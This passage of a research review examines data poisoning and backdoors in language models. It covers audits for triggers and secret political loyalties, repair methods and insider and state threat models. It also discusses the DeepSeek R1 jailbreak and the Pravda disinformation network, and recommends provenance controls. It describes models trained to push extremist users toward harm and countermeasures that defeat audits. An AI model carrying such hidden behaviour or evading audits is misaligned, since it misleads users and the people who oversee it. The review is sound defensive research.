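| What sets off the backdoor | Random order | Ranked by activations |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| A user in acute emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a request for a policy position | 0.31 | 0.62 |
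| A fixed, meaningless string | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The four semantic triggers were easier to find than the fixed string. Ordinary prompts are often close in meaning to a topic or situation, but few resemble a meaningless string. One would expect Microsoft's scanner to find the fixed string more easily. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's first step on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poison. An auditor who can run both methods has good reason to do so.

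The test was somewhat generous because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain some like these. That is likely for Harry Potter but less certain for a narrower subject. Some prompts will also rank highest even when the model is clean, so a person still has to decide whether the highest-scoring prompts point to tampering.

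### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

When a supplier fine-tunes a public model, the auditor can compare the result with the original. One approach subtracts the old parameters from the new ones in each part of the network and breaks the difference into simple components:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component describes a learned reaction, in which *v*ᵢ is the internal pattern the model now responds to, *u*ᵢ is what it adds to its activations in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the reaction. The auditor then ranks words by how much more likely each *u*ᵢ makes them. If fine-tuning has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of these rankings.

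Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. Any question about classical music triggered one backdoor, and any question about a certain businessman triggered another. The backdoors and their variants made 12 settings, and in 11 of them the best method's first ten words included one that named the planted behaviour. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to recognise the relevant word among many unrelated ones.

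Methods that compare the two models' behaviour on ordinary text worked about as well on the basic backdoors, but they often failed once the researchers also trained the backdoored model to match the original on ordinary text. Comparing parameters still worked in that case, but it failed when the researchers rearranged the parameters without changing the model's behaviour. No method worked against both countermeasures. Both countermeasures require control over training or the finished parameters, so someone who only supplies data can't use them, though an employee might.

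The team also built a method for finding the trigger. It often ranked the trigger first or second, but the trigger ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method detects what a model has learned to recognize, and training on normal answers can also teach a model to recognize a film title. So an auditor would have to test whether the suspected trigger changes the model's answers.

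Comparing two versions of a model can only reveal changes made between them. If the poison was in the pretraining corpus, both versions contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other removes the evidence.

### A test of audits for secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested whether audits could find a secret loyalty with a narrow trigger. Their models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, favoured one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action. They did so in about 70% of test conversations with this trigger, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without it, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

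The audits used only the models' outputs. The researchers told the auditor progressively more, from the possibility of a hidden objective to the full details of the loyalty. At each information level, they used five static techniques, meaning sets of prompts that do not adapt to the model's answers. These included asking direct questions, writing the start of the model's reply, and having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and information level, then checked by hand every response that a judge model had flagged.

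| What the auditor knows | Verified detections, by technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that sets off this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician whom the model favours | 0% to 17% |

The first three rows cover more than 3,000 responses, with no verified detections. Knowing the condition helped only if the auditor also knew whom the model favoured. The highest rate, 17%, came from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

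Lamerton and Roger describe detection in the last row as low. It averaged about 5% across the four models in the main comparison, including a variant trained without counterexamples. But these figures are shares of responses, and an auditor doesn't need every response to reveal the loyalty. The 17% means five revealing answers out of 30, which would be enough to start an investigation, especially since the untampered models produced none. For an auditor who already suspects a particular politician, the result is more encouraging than it looks as a percentage. In models trained on more diluted poison, however, no technique revealed the loyalty in more than about 3% of responses.

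The researchers also used Petri, the automated auditor that had barely distinguished Phantom Transfer models from a clean one. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level of information it was given. Its scores did not reliably separate loyal models from untampered ones until it was told both the politician and the condition. It then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the untampered 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so harmful answers alone did not show that someone had planted a loyalty.

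Comparing politicians gave clearer evidence. When the auditor had full knowledge, the static techniques detected loyalty to the right politician in 18% of responses from the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 4% to 8% for each of four other politicians. An auditor could in principle repeat this for every plausible beneficiary and condition, but testing 100 beneficiaries under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. The auditor would have to narrow the list by asking who had both a motive and access.

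Reading the training data worked better than questioning the models. The researchers mixed the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, took 100 random examples from each mixture and asked an LLM judge to rate how concerning they were on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Examples rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

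These counts are very small, but they suggest that precision fell because the poison became rarer, not because the judge got worse. The judge flagged two clean examples in every sample and, based on the poisoned share, caught roughly a third to a half of the poison each time.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, even at the lowest share. But a clean sample would probably also produce two flags, so someone would have to read the flagged examples to find out whether the dataset was poisoned.

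The poison also looked far from normal, since it showed an assistant encouraging extremists. The judge's success is therefore little evidence that it would work against poison such as warm film reviews or the terse answers of Phantom Transfer. Lamerton and Roger warn that hidden-trait methods might evade this kind of monitoring. They did not try probes or other methods that examine the model's internals, which might have worked better than questioning it.

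### Repairing a model without knowing the trigger

If a test suggests a backdoor but cannot identify the trigger, the developer can try to remove it anyway. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack (2026)* states the goal precisely. Let *x* be an ordinary prompt, τ(*x*) the same prompt with the trigger, θ the backdoored model and θ′ the repaired one. The repair succeeds if

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

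A repaired model should respond to a prompt containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent, and should answer ordinary prompts as it did before the repair. A developer can check the second condition with ordinary tests, but needs to know the trigger to check the first.

Further training on clean data is the obvious remedy for a backdoor, but its results vary. Luong and Chen report in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that low-rank adaptation, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, is notably ineffective at removing backdoors. They found that it changes the parameters too weakly and partly preserves the directions that respond to the trigger.

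Several groups have tried to remove a backdoor by planting a second one and then removing that. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization (2026)* reports that training a model to ignore one backdoor can also remove others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense (2026)* describes the same strategy and explains it by internal mechanisms that the backdoors share. If two backdoors use some of the same mechanisms to turn a trigger into a change of behaviour, disabling them for one backdoor can disable them for both.

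*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* tests a version called defensive poisoning on fluent triggers. The developer adds a few harmless backdoors to the training data, trains the model, and then uses 128 clean examples to train it to ignore them. The attacker's poison made up 20% of the data and taught the models to be abusive. The table gives attack success rates for two triggers that contain no odd words: an unusual sentence structure, and the style of a request reworded by another language model.

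| Defence | Llama 2, structure | Llama 2, style | Qwen3, structure | Qwen3, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 60.6% |
| ONION | 86.6% | 53.7% | 83.4% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 94.5% | 1.8% | 79.8% | 7.3% |
| Mixing in a clean model's parameters | 80.3% | 0.5% | 59.6% | 0% |
| Defensive poisoning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A little clean fine-tuning almost eliminated one of the two fluent triggers, style, but hardly affected the other, sentence structure. Defensive poisoning removed both, and when the planted behaviour was refusing to answer, it kept their success rate below 3%. However, it also made the Qwen3 model with the sentence-structure trigger worse at ordinary instructions. The share it answered properly fell from 83.5% to 78.0%, compared with 90.4% for a model that had never been poisoned.

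The defense's success depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On a smaller model, the sentence-structure attack still worked 99.1% of the time with one defensive trigger, 0% with two or four, and 81.7% with six. The researchers suggest that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure how often the attack still works. The method also requires control over the original training, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

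*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) proposes a way to repair a finished model. Antipov (2026) explains the method in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each and look for internal components that all of these backdoors affect. They suppress those components in the suspect model, then fine-tune it briefly to restore the quality of its answers. The method reduced attacks that changed the content of answers, caused needless refusals or inserted dangerous code.

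Antipov also reports that two other methods cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. One removes suspicious directions from the small set of parameters added in fine-tuning. The other steers the backdoor into a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can switch that part off. These results don't measure how well the repairs work when the trigger is a style or a topic.

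Because detection is uncertain, a developer might consider repairing every model as a precaution. *Suppression Is Not Erasure (2026)* examines a repair that deletes the strongest direction from the parameters added in fine-tuning, whatever that direction does. The researchers applied it to a clean model that had learned to give concise answers. The average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, because brevity was the main thing fine-tuning had taught the model. They recommend testing each model's behaviour first and repairing only the models that look suspicious.

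## Insiders, contractors and states

How well a filter or a model audit works depends partly on who is trying to get past it. An outsider who writes warm reviews of *The Glass Orchard* can only hope that the film website will collect them. An employee there can count how many of those reviews are in the training set, add more, and read the code of the filter that checks them.

### What each actor can reach, know and risk

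| Actor | What they can reach | What they know of the filters | Control over placement | What they risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider posting on the web | Pretraining text and some public datasets | Only what developers publish | Low | Little, if the posts are anonymous |
| Contractor or data supplier | The data they deliver | A little, from instructions and rejected work | High within their own data, none over the final mixture | Loss of business, possible prosecution |
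| Employee | Every stage their permissions cover | Often a great deal | High | Criminal prosecution and civil claims |
| AI model that writes or grades training data | Its own answers or scores | Whatever its instructions reveal | High within its own output | Retraining or withdrawal |
| State | Any of these routes, through posting, recruitment or intrusion | Depends on the route | Depends on the route | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |

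The risks listed for employees, models and states come from Banerjee and Aarne's threat assessment. The entries for contractors are inferences from how such work is usually organised. The best-supported entry is the outsider's low control, because the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested kept only 5.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, and an outsider can't find out which ones.

Banerjee and Aarne also rank the actors by how likely they are to attack, and here they rely on judgement. They consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They think terrorist groups might well try but would probably manage only crude poisoning of public datasets. They put states first mainly because states have sabotaged other technology, such as industrial control systems. That is good evidence that states are willing to commit sabotage, but not that they are interested in training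 data.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for an Israeli security think tank, gives a longer list that includes criminals, business rivals and activists. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because tampering with a model pays badly compared with ransomware or theft, while Hershkovitz includes them because a poisoned fraud detector could let illegal payments through. Both may be right, since Banerjee and Aarne consider only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and a bank's fraud detector is a smaller target that criminals could profit from directly.

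Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents, though none involved a tampered model. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and attract less attention. The legal deterrent is uncertain. US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-fraud law covers an employee who subverts a model through access they were entitled to use.

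They also suspect, though they offer no measurements, that developers vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web text because developers expect attacks from the public and underestimate the risk from their own staff. If so, developers are neglecting the datasets that are easiest to inspect, since some are small enough for people to read.

### An experiment with an insider

*Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker inside an AI company. The attacker is either an employee who can edit the training data or the scoring instructions, or a model the company uses to write data or score answers. The attacker knows the company's defences, while the company knows the purpose of the training but not the attacker's aim. In the experiments, the training was meant to produce shorter answers, and the attacker's aim was to make the trained model fond of either turkeys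 or the United Kingdom.

The researchers tested two kinds of attack on a 12-billion-parameter model. One poisoned the fine-tuning data and closely resembled Phantom Transfer, which some of the same researchers published later. The other poisoned the rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the model was rewarded for praising the target as well as for being brief.

Both attacks worked before filtering. An attack counted as a success if the model chose the target in more than 40% of comparisons, up from about 20%, or named it as its favourite more than 20% of the time. Reward poisoning could succeed with a quarter of the requests poisoned, while the fine-tuning attack needed about three-quarters of the data to be poisoned. Scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, which a developer would probably notice. Some of that drop may have come from training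 the model to be brief.

The researchers then tried filtering the data with an LLM judge, a word-frequency filter and a semantic filter. The semantic filter flagged examples whose representations lay closer to the rest of the suspect data than to clean data. Each table cell gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate if the dataset contained clean examples.

| Filter | Fine-tuning, turkeys | Fine-tuning, UK | Rewards, turkeys | Rewards, UK, handmade requests | Rewards, UK, existing requests |
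|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| LLM judge | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The fine-tuning datasets in these tests were entirely poisoned, so they can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. But the researchers had set the word-frequency filter to flag about 5% of clean data, and it flagged 2% and 6% of the poisoned data, so it probably couldn't distinguish poisoned data from clean data.

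The filters did better against reward poisoning largely because the poisoned requests have to lead towards the target subject, which makes them resemble one another. The scoring can reward praise of turkeys, for example, only when the model talks about turkeys. The fine-tuning attack instead used ordinary requests and left out any answer that openly mentioned the target.

The choice of subject also mattered. Turkeys appeared in 0.1% of the original data and the United Kingdom in 2.2%. If a quarter of the requests lead to the chosen subject, turkeys become about 250 times as common as usual and the United Kingdom about 11 times. The semantic filter would leave about 40 of the 125 poisoned requests in the 500-request turkey dataset, lowering the poisoned share from 25% to about 10%. It would leave about 118 of the handmade poisoned requests about the United Kingdom, or 24% of the remaining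 data.

It is less clear whether filtering stopped the attacks. Models trained on the filtered requests chose the target less often in nearly every case. But for the United Kingdom, removing requests at random had about the same effect, even though it leaves the poisoned share unchanged and so should have had none. Draganov and colleagues therefore can't rule out that those attacks failed by chance. The same models' scores on the general test ranged from 19% to 57%, which suggests the runs were noisy. For turkeys, the filters consistently beat random removal, so their success there is more believable.

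The low false positive rates may not carry over to other data either. The researchers ran two of the filters on an unpoisoned set of harmful requests, of the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. A word-frequency filter set to flag 10% of clean data flagged 77.6% of these requests, and the semantic filter flagged 13.6%. Both filters detect unusual data, and a company's training data includes unusual datasets for good reasons.

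### Where developers trust their suppliers

Few developers make all their own data and models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the field's shared tools, datasets and pretrained models to a well that many people draw from and that is hard to test for poison.

A developer who pays contractors to label data or write answers typically checks a sample and trusts the rest. This can catch a careless contractor, but a dishonest one who supplies only correct labels would pass. Hershkovitz distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to do conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a state or a rival, who plant something subtle and lasting. The distinction is plausible, but the memorandum supports it with general literature on threats rather than known cases of poisoned training data.

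Developers who use public datasets trust the maintainer and may assume that earlier users would have noticed a problem. That assumption is weak if those users relied on the same filters. CSET warns that altering a small part of a dataset can teach false patterns to every system trained on it.

A developer can also download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a trained model, and build on it. Good test scores offer little reassurance that the checkpoint is safe, and a malware scan may miss a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the backdoor is a conditional response the model has learned, so the file need not contain any malicious code.

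The consequences are more serious when the model is an agent. A person might notice a chatbot's bad advice before following it, but an agent with permission to run commands may run them before anyone can check them. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft post about coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer.

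### Known incidents

In the memorandum, Hershkovitz presents four cases of data poisoning as prominent real-world examples, but two of them are research: the work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and image datasets, and a 2018 study of a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several recent incidents to state-aligned contractors, but cites mostly academic papers and surveys for this, not reports of incidents.

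The third and fourth cases involve real attackers. In 2016, a group of Twitter users fed abuse to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Within 16 hours Tay was posting Holocaust denial, and Microsoft shut it down. The poison was obviously not normal text. The fourth case is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites.

Banerjee and Aarne cite a different example, in which text in public code repositories later affected DeepSeek R1. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), is less conclusive than their summary suggests. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a prompt that referred to this work got DeepSeek R1 to drop its restrictions, reportedly without a live internet connection. Figueroa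 and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained the model on the repository.

They may be right, but they don't report having access to DeepSeek's training data or comparing the result with a similar prompt that did not mention Pliny. The model could have learned about the jailbreaks from other people's posts, or it could simply have complied with a request to act unrestricted. Even if the repository was in the training data, it was an open collection of jailbreaks, so the case is weak evidence about poison that looks normal.

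Pliny also jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and some observers described this as poisoned training data too. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny attributed it to the model's search tool finding text planted online months earlier. A security researcher quoted in the article called it indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in material it reads while answering, without any change to its parameters.

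### The Pravda network and live search

Accounts of Pravda, a network of more than 180 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material, often blur the same distinction. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data", which suggests pages that a chatbot looks up while answering.

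Later tests found smaller effects. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all those citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The study attributes them to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources are scarce. It also criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged the claims as disinformation.

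Data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models, tested on contested topics with little mainstream coverage, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. By contrast, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, since a chatbot can debunk a story more easily when its search finds a reliable account.

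The largest of these studies, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), suggests that Pravda itself has little influence on the answers. It examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election, and the researchers mainly blame how assistants select sources.

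### Propaganda in training data

All of these chatbots could search the web, so the tests can't show whether propaganda has changed any model's parameters. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) addresses that question by counting Pravda articles in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all of them were in a single monthly release of about 2 billion pages, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

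DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, could not test whether a model had learned from these articles. The model it used, Llama 3.1, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before Pravda published most of them. But Llama could continue a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word from its opening sentence. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab found no trace in Llama of nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation. Many pages from a Chinese network were archived without any article text, because the crawler does not run the scripts that load it.

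DFRLab says that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It also cites the Souly team's result with 250 documents, but that involved a meaningless trigger. On a widely reported subject, 40,000 pages compete with far more text from other sources. They could have more influence on a claim that hardly anyone else has written about, or in a language with less training data. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily endorse its claims when asked about them.

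There is better evidence that governments influence models by controlling what people can publish. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The study found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls its media can influence training data without hiding anything from a filter or even thinking about AI.

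A June 2026 article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarises a Bloomberg investigation into 73 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents include plans for Wikipedia-like websites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online before their hosting provider blocked them. The documents are strong evidence that the agency intended to influence chatbots, but they don't show that any model learned from the sites.

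### What the lack of confirmed cases means

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an insider or a state planted a backdoor in a frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne would have good reason to cite such a case, but the only real-world attack on a model they describe is the DeepSeek one. Banerjee, writing separately, concedes that few successful sabotage operations of any kind are known, but suggests that this may be survivorship bias, since nobody hears about the most successful ones.

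How much the silence tells us depends on how often such an attack would come to light. If there have been *n* attacks and each had an independent probability *d* of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If *d* is 10%, five attacks would all stay secret 59% of the time, but fifty would do so only 0.5% of the time. The lack of known attacks is therefore fair evidence against widespread tampering but weak evidence against a handful of cases. Nobody knows *d*, and the poor results of audits for secret loyalties suggest it could be well below 10%.

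### Whether a state would choose training data

A sceptic can accept that poisoning is possible and still doubt that a state would bother. A state that wants to get into a bank's computers can attack the bank directly. A state that has broken into an AI company could steal the model, which is useful immediately. It could also replace the model with a version it had trained and tested itself, instead of hoping that poisoned data has the intended effect in the company's next training run. Even a small edit might be enough, since Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent.

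The main reply is that changes to a finished model are easier to detect. Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits. Banerjee and Aarne point out that cruder tampering, such as adding random noise to the parameters, causes a sudden drop in performance that is noticeable when the model is compared with the developer's saved copies. They take replacing the whole model more seriously, but a developer can detect this by comparing the model's checksum, or hash, with that of the approved version. A backdoor from poisoned data is already in the model when the developer approves it, so the checksum matches.

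Poisoning could also reach more targets than separate intrusions. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that introduces subtle flaws only into American software, giving a foreign intelligence service access to thousands of organisations at once. Such an attack would require a much more precise backdoor than outsiders have been shown to plant. In the pretraining experiments on agents, 250 poisoned documents had no effect, and much larger amounts had erratic effects.

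The reply is most convincing when the attacker already has access to the training data and wants a change that will survive later integrity checks. This attacker could be an employee, or a state that has recruited one. The reply is much less convincing for a state working from outside, because a false story can appear in a chatbot's answers as soon as the chatbot's search tool finds the page. The same story placed in training data has to get through the filters, and then it can't affect answers until a new model comes out months later.

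## How to audit training data when its content looks normal

Even if an auditor can't tell an attacker's warm review of *The Glass Orchard* from a fan club's, they can still check who wrote it, who has changed it since, and whether the website trained its model on the exact version that people approved. The record of where data came from and what people did to it is called its provenance.

Provenance can narrow down who could have tampered with the data and when. It also exposes some kinds of tampering no matter how ordinary the text looks, but it can't show that a text is harmless.

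### What each control stops

The US National Security Agency gives detailed advice on this in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Banerjee and Aarne give a longer list of controls for frontier developers. The table draws on both, but its last two columns are inferences from how each control works.

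| Control | Whom it stops or exposes | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | A stranger who passes data off as a trusted supplier's | A trusted supplier who is the attacker |
| Cryptographic hashes | Anyone who changes a file after someone recorded its hash | Anyone who poisoned the file earlier |
| Write-once storage | An employee or intruder who tries to overwrite approved data | Anyone who poisoned the data before storage |
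| Approval by two people | One employee acting alone and in secret | Two who collude, or one whose change looks harmless |
| Logs of every transformation | An employee who adds or drops examples during cleaning | Someone who controls both the cleaning and the log |
| Records of which model wrote synthetic data | Someone who uses an unapproved model | Someone who has tampered with an approved model |
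| Planted test samples | Someone who weakens or replaces a filter | Anyone whose poison is unlike the samples |

SHA-256, a common way to compute a file's hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But an employee who can edit both the file and the list of hashes can change the file and update its hash to match, so the list needs protection too.

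For this, the NSA recommends a signed ledger to which people can add entries but from which they can't remove any. A standard way to build one is to include the previous hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry, such as "Maria approved file 12", and *H* is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole ledger could recalculate those hashes, so a separate team or an outside auditor should keep a copy of the latest hash.

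Requiring two people to approve new data is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the second person sees the same ordinary text that got past the filters. Two hundred extra film reviews, for example, look like a routine update. The approver should also ask where the reviews came from and why the dataset needs them. A dishonest employee would then have to put a false explanation on record, and an investigator could check it later.

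Logs are most useful when someone else can repeat the work. If a fixed program cleaned the data, a colleague can rerun the program on the stored original and should get a file with the same hash. This check may fail if a language model rewrote the text, because its output can vary between runs. The developer then has to keep the rewritten text and compare samples of it with the original.

Banerjee and Aarne consider it critical to record which model wrote each synthetic example. They reason that subliminal learning works only when the teacher and student share a base model, so a developer with good records can give special scrutiny to data from such teachers. Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models, so that reasoning doesn't cover it, but the records still help. Jürß and Liò's method for finding a dataset's hidden preference worked best with a clean copy of the teacher, which an auditor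 can't get without knowing which model the teacher was.

Planted samples test the filter, not the data. Suppose a filter normally catches 90% of one known kind of poison, and the developer plants 100 examples of it. The filter should catch about 90, with a standard deviation of 3. If it catches only 70, someone has probably changed the filter, by accident or on purpose. The developer must track the samples and remove any that the filter misses before training. The test also doesn't reveal poison that the filter could never catch. A filter that finds strange strings but passes every warm film review will get a perfect score if all the samples contain strange strings.

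### A fine-tuning set from supplier to training run

Suppose the film website wants a chatbot and orders 20,000 question-answer pairs from a supplier. A cleaning program removes duplicates and badly formatted pairs, leaving 18,000. The website mixes these with 82,000 examples from elsewhere and fine-tunes a model on the result.

| Handover | Check | What a failed check suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier to website | Compare the file's hash with the one the supplier signed | Someone changed the file on the way |
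| Original to cleaned data | A second employee reruns the cleaning program and compares hashes | Someone added, altered or dropped examples by hand |
| Cleaned data to storage | Two people sign the hash of the version they approve | The file lacks proper approval |
| Storage to mixture | Compare every ingredient with a list of approved hashes | The mixture contains unapproved data |
| Mixture to training run | Recompute the hash just before training | Someone changed the mixture after approval |

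An employee might replace 200 of the 18,000 cleaned pairs with others that read just as well. The number of pairs stays the same and an LLM judge flags nothing, but the second employee's rerun produces a different hash. If the replacement happens after approval, the later checks should catch it. The NSA advises developers to abort the training run when the final check fails and to audit the whole database.

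Even a successful final check shows only that the training program had the right file, and the program might also have read another one. A training log can help detect this. Two passes through 100,000 examples should make 200,000 readings, so a total of 200,400 would need explaining. But whoever controls the training program may also control its log. Repeating the whole run would be better evidence, except that two runs can produce slightly different models even without tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an auditor who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering, and they call for research into training that gives the same result every time.

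None of these checks can detect the attack if the supplier is the attacker. Suppose 300 of the original 20,000 answers praise *The Glass Orchard*, politely and without factual errors. The supplier signs the file, the hashes match at every handover, and two honest employees approve the data. The website can then prove that nobody changed the file after the supplier sent it, but it has still trained its model on the attacker's answers.

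The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. A dishonest supplier would sign anyway, and so would an honest one whose staff had deceived it. The certificate mainly gives the buyer someone to hold responsible.

A comparison with a second supplier would be more informative. If another company fills the same order and 20 of its 20,000 answers mention the film, the first supplier's 300 are far too many to be chance. The cause could still be innocent, such as a group of writers who had just seen the film. The website might then check who wrote the 300 answers, but if the supplier compiled the list of writers, it could have invented the names. Records that the website collects itself, such as by having the writers log in to its own system, are harder to fake. Banerjee and Aarne say that suppliers still need better ways to prove the integrity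 of their data to customers.

The website could also limit how much data it takes from any one supplier. This should help against attacks like Phantom Transfer, whose success depended on the share of data that was poisoned. It would do much less against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in fine-tuned chatbots with 50 to 90 examples, because a supplier limited to 1% of the mixture would still contribute 1,000 examples.

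The records matter most if someone later exposes the supplier. The website can then look up every model it trained on that supplier's data, remove the data and train replacements. Without records, it would have to distrust every model from that period.

### Web pages with unknown authors

For web text, a developer can record the address of each page, the time of collection and a hash of what the crawler received. These records show whether anyone changed the text afterwards, but not who wrote it. For example, if an attacker posts a comment under a newspaper article, the recorded address is the newspaper's.

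The NSA acknowledges that hashes do little to establish trust in crawled pages, because there is no verified original to compare them with. Web pages also change often for ordinary reasons, so a large change between two visits is only weak evidence of tampering.

The origin and date of documents are still useful when auditors examine many documents together. DFRLab could count the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl because the archive keeps each page's address and date, and a sudden surge from one network is conspicuous even if every article reads like ordinary news. This works for sites that someone has already linked to a propaganda network, but it wouldn't catch comments scattered across thousands of unrelated sites.

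The NSA proposes relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer might use an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many sites to get one pair accepted. This has serious drawbacks for text. Pravda republishes the same material on many websites, so its material would pass a simple count of sites. The rule would also exclude anything published on only one site, including much of the specialised writing that makes the web worth collecting.

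The audit would also have to count copies before the developer removes duplicates, since afterwards every text appears only once. For Olmo 3, that means checking roughly 38 billion documents instead of 9.7 billion.

The NSA advises organisations that can't properly check crawled data not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists. That may work for a hospital that wants a small specialised model, but a developer of general language models could hardly follow it. Most of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, for example, come from Common Crawl.

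### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Suppose the website's chatbot starts praising *The Glass Orchard* in answers about other films. An auditor can use data attribution to try to identify the training examples responsible. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes data attribution as a mapping from behaviour to data, whereas the paper's own aim is to predict unintended behaviour before training begins.

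The most direct method would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see whether the praise stops. Testing 100,000 examples this way would take 100,000 training runs.

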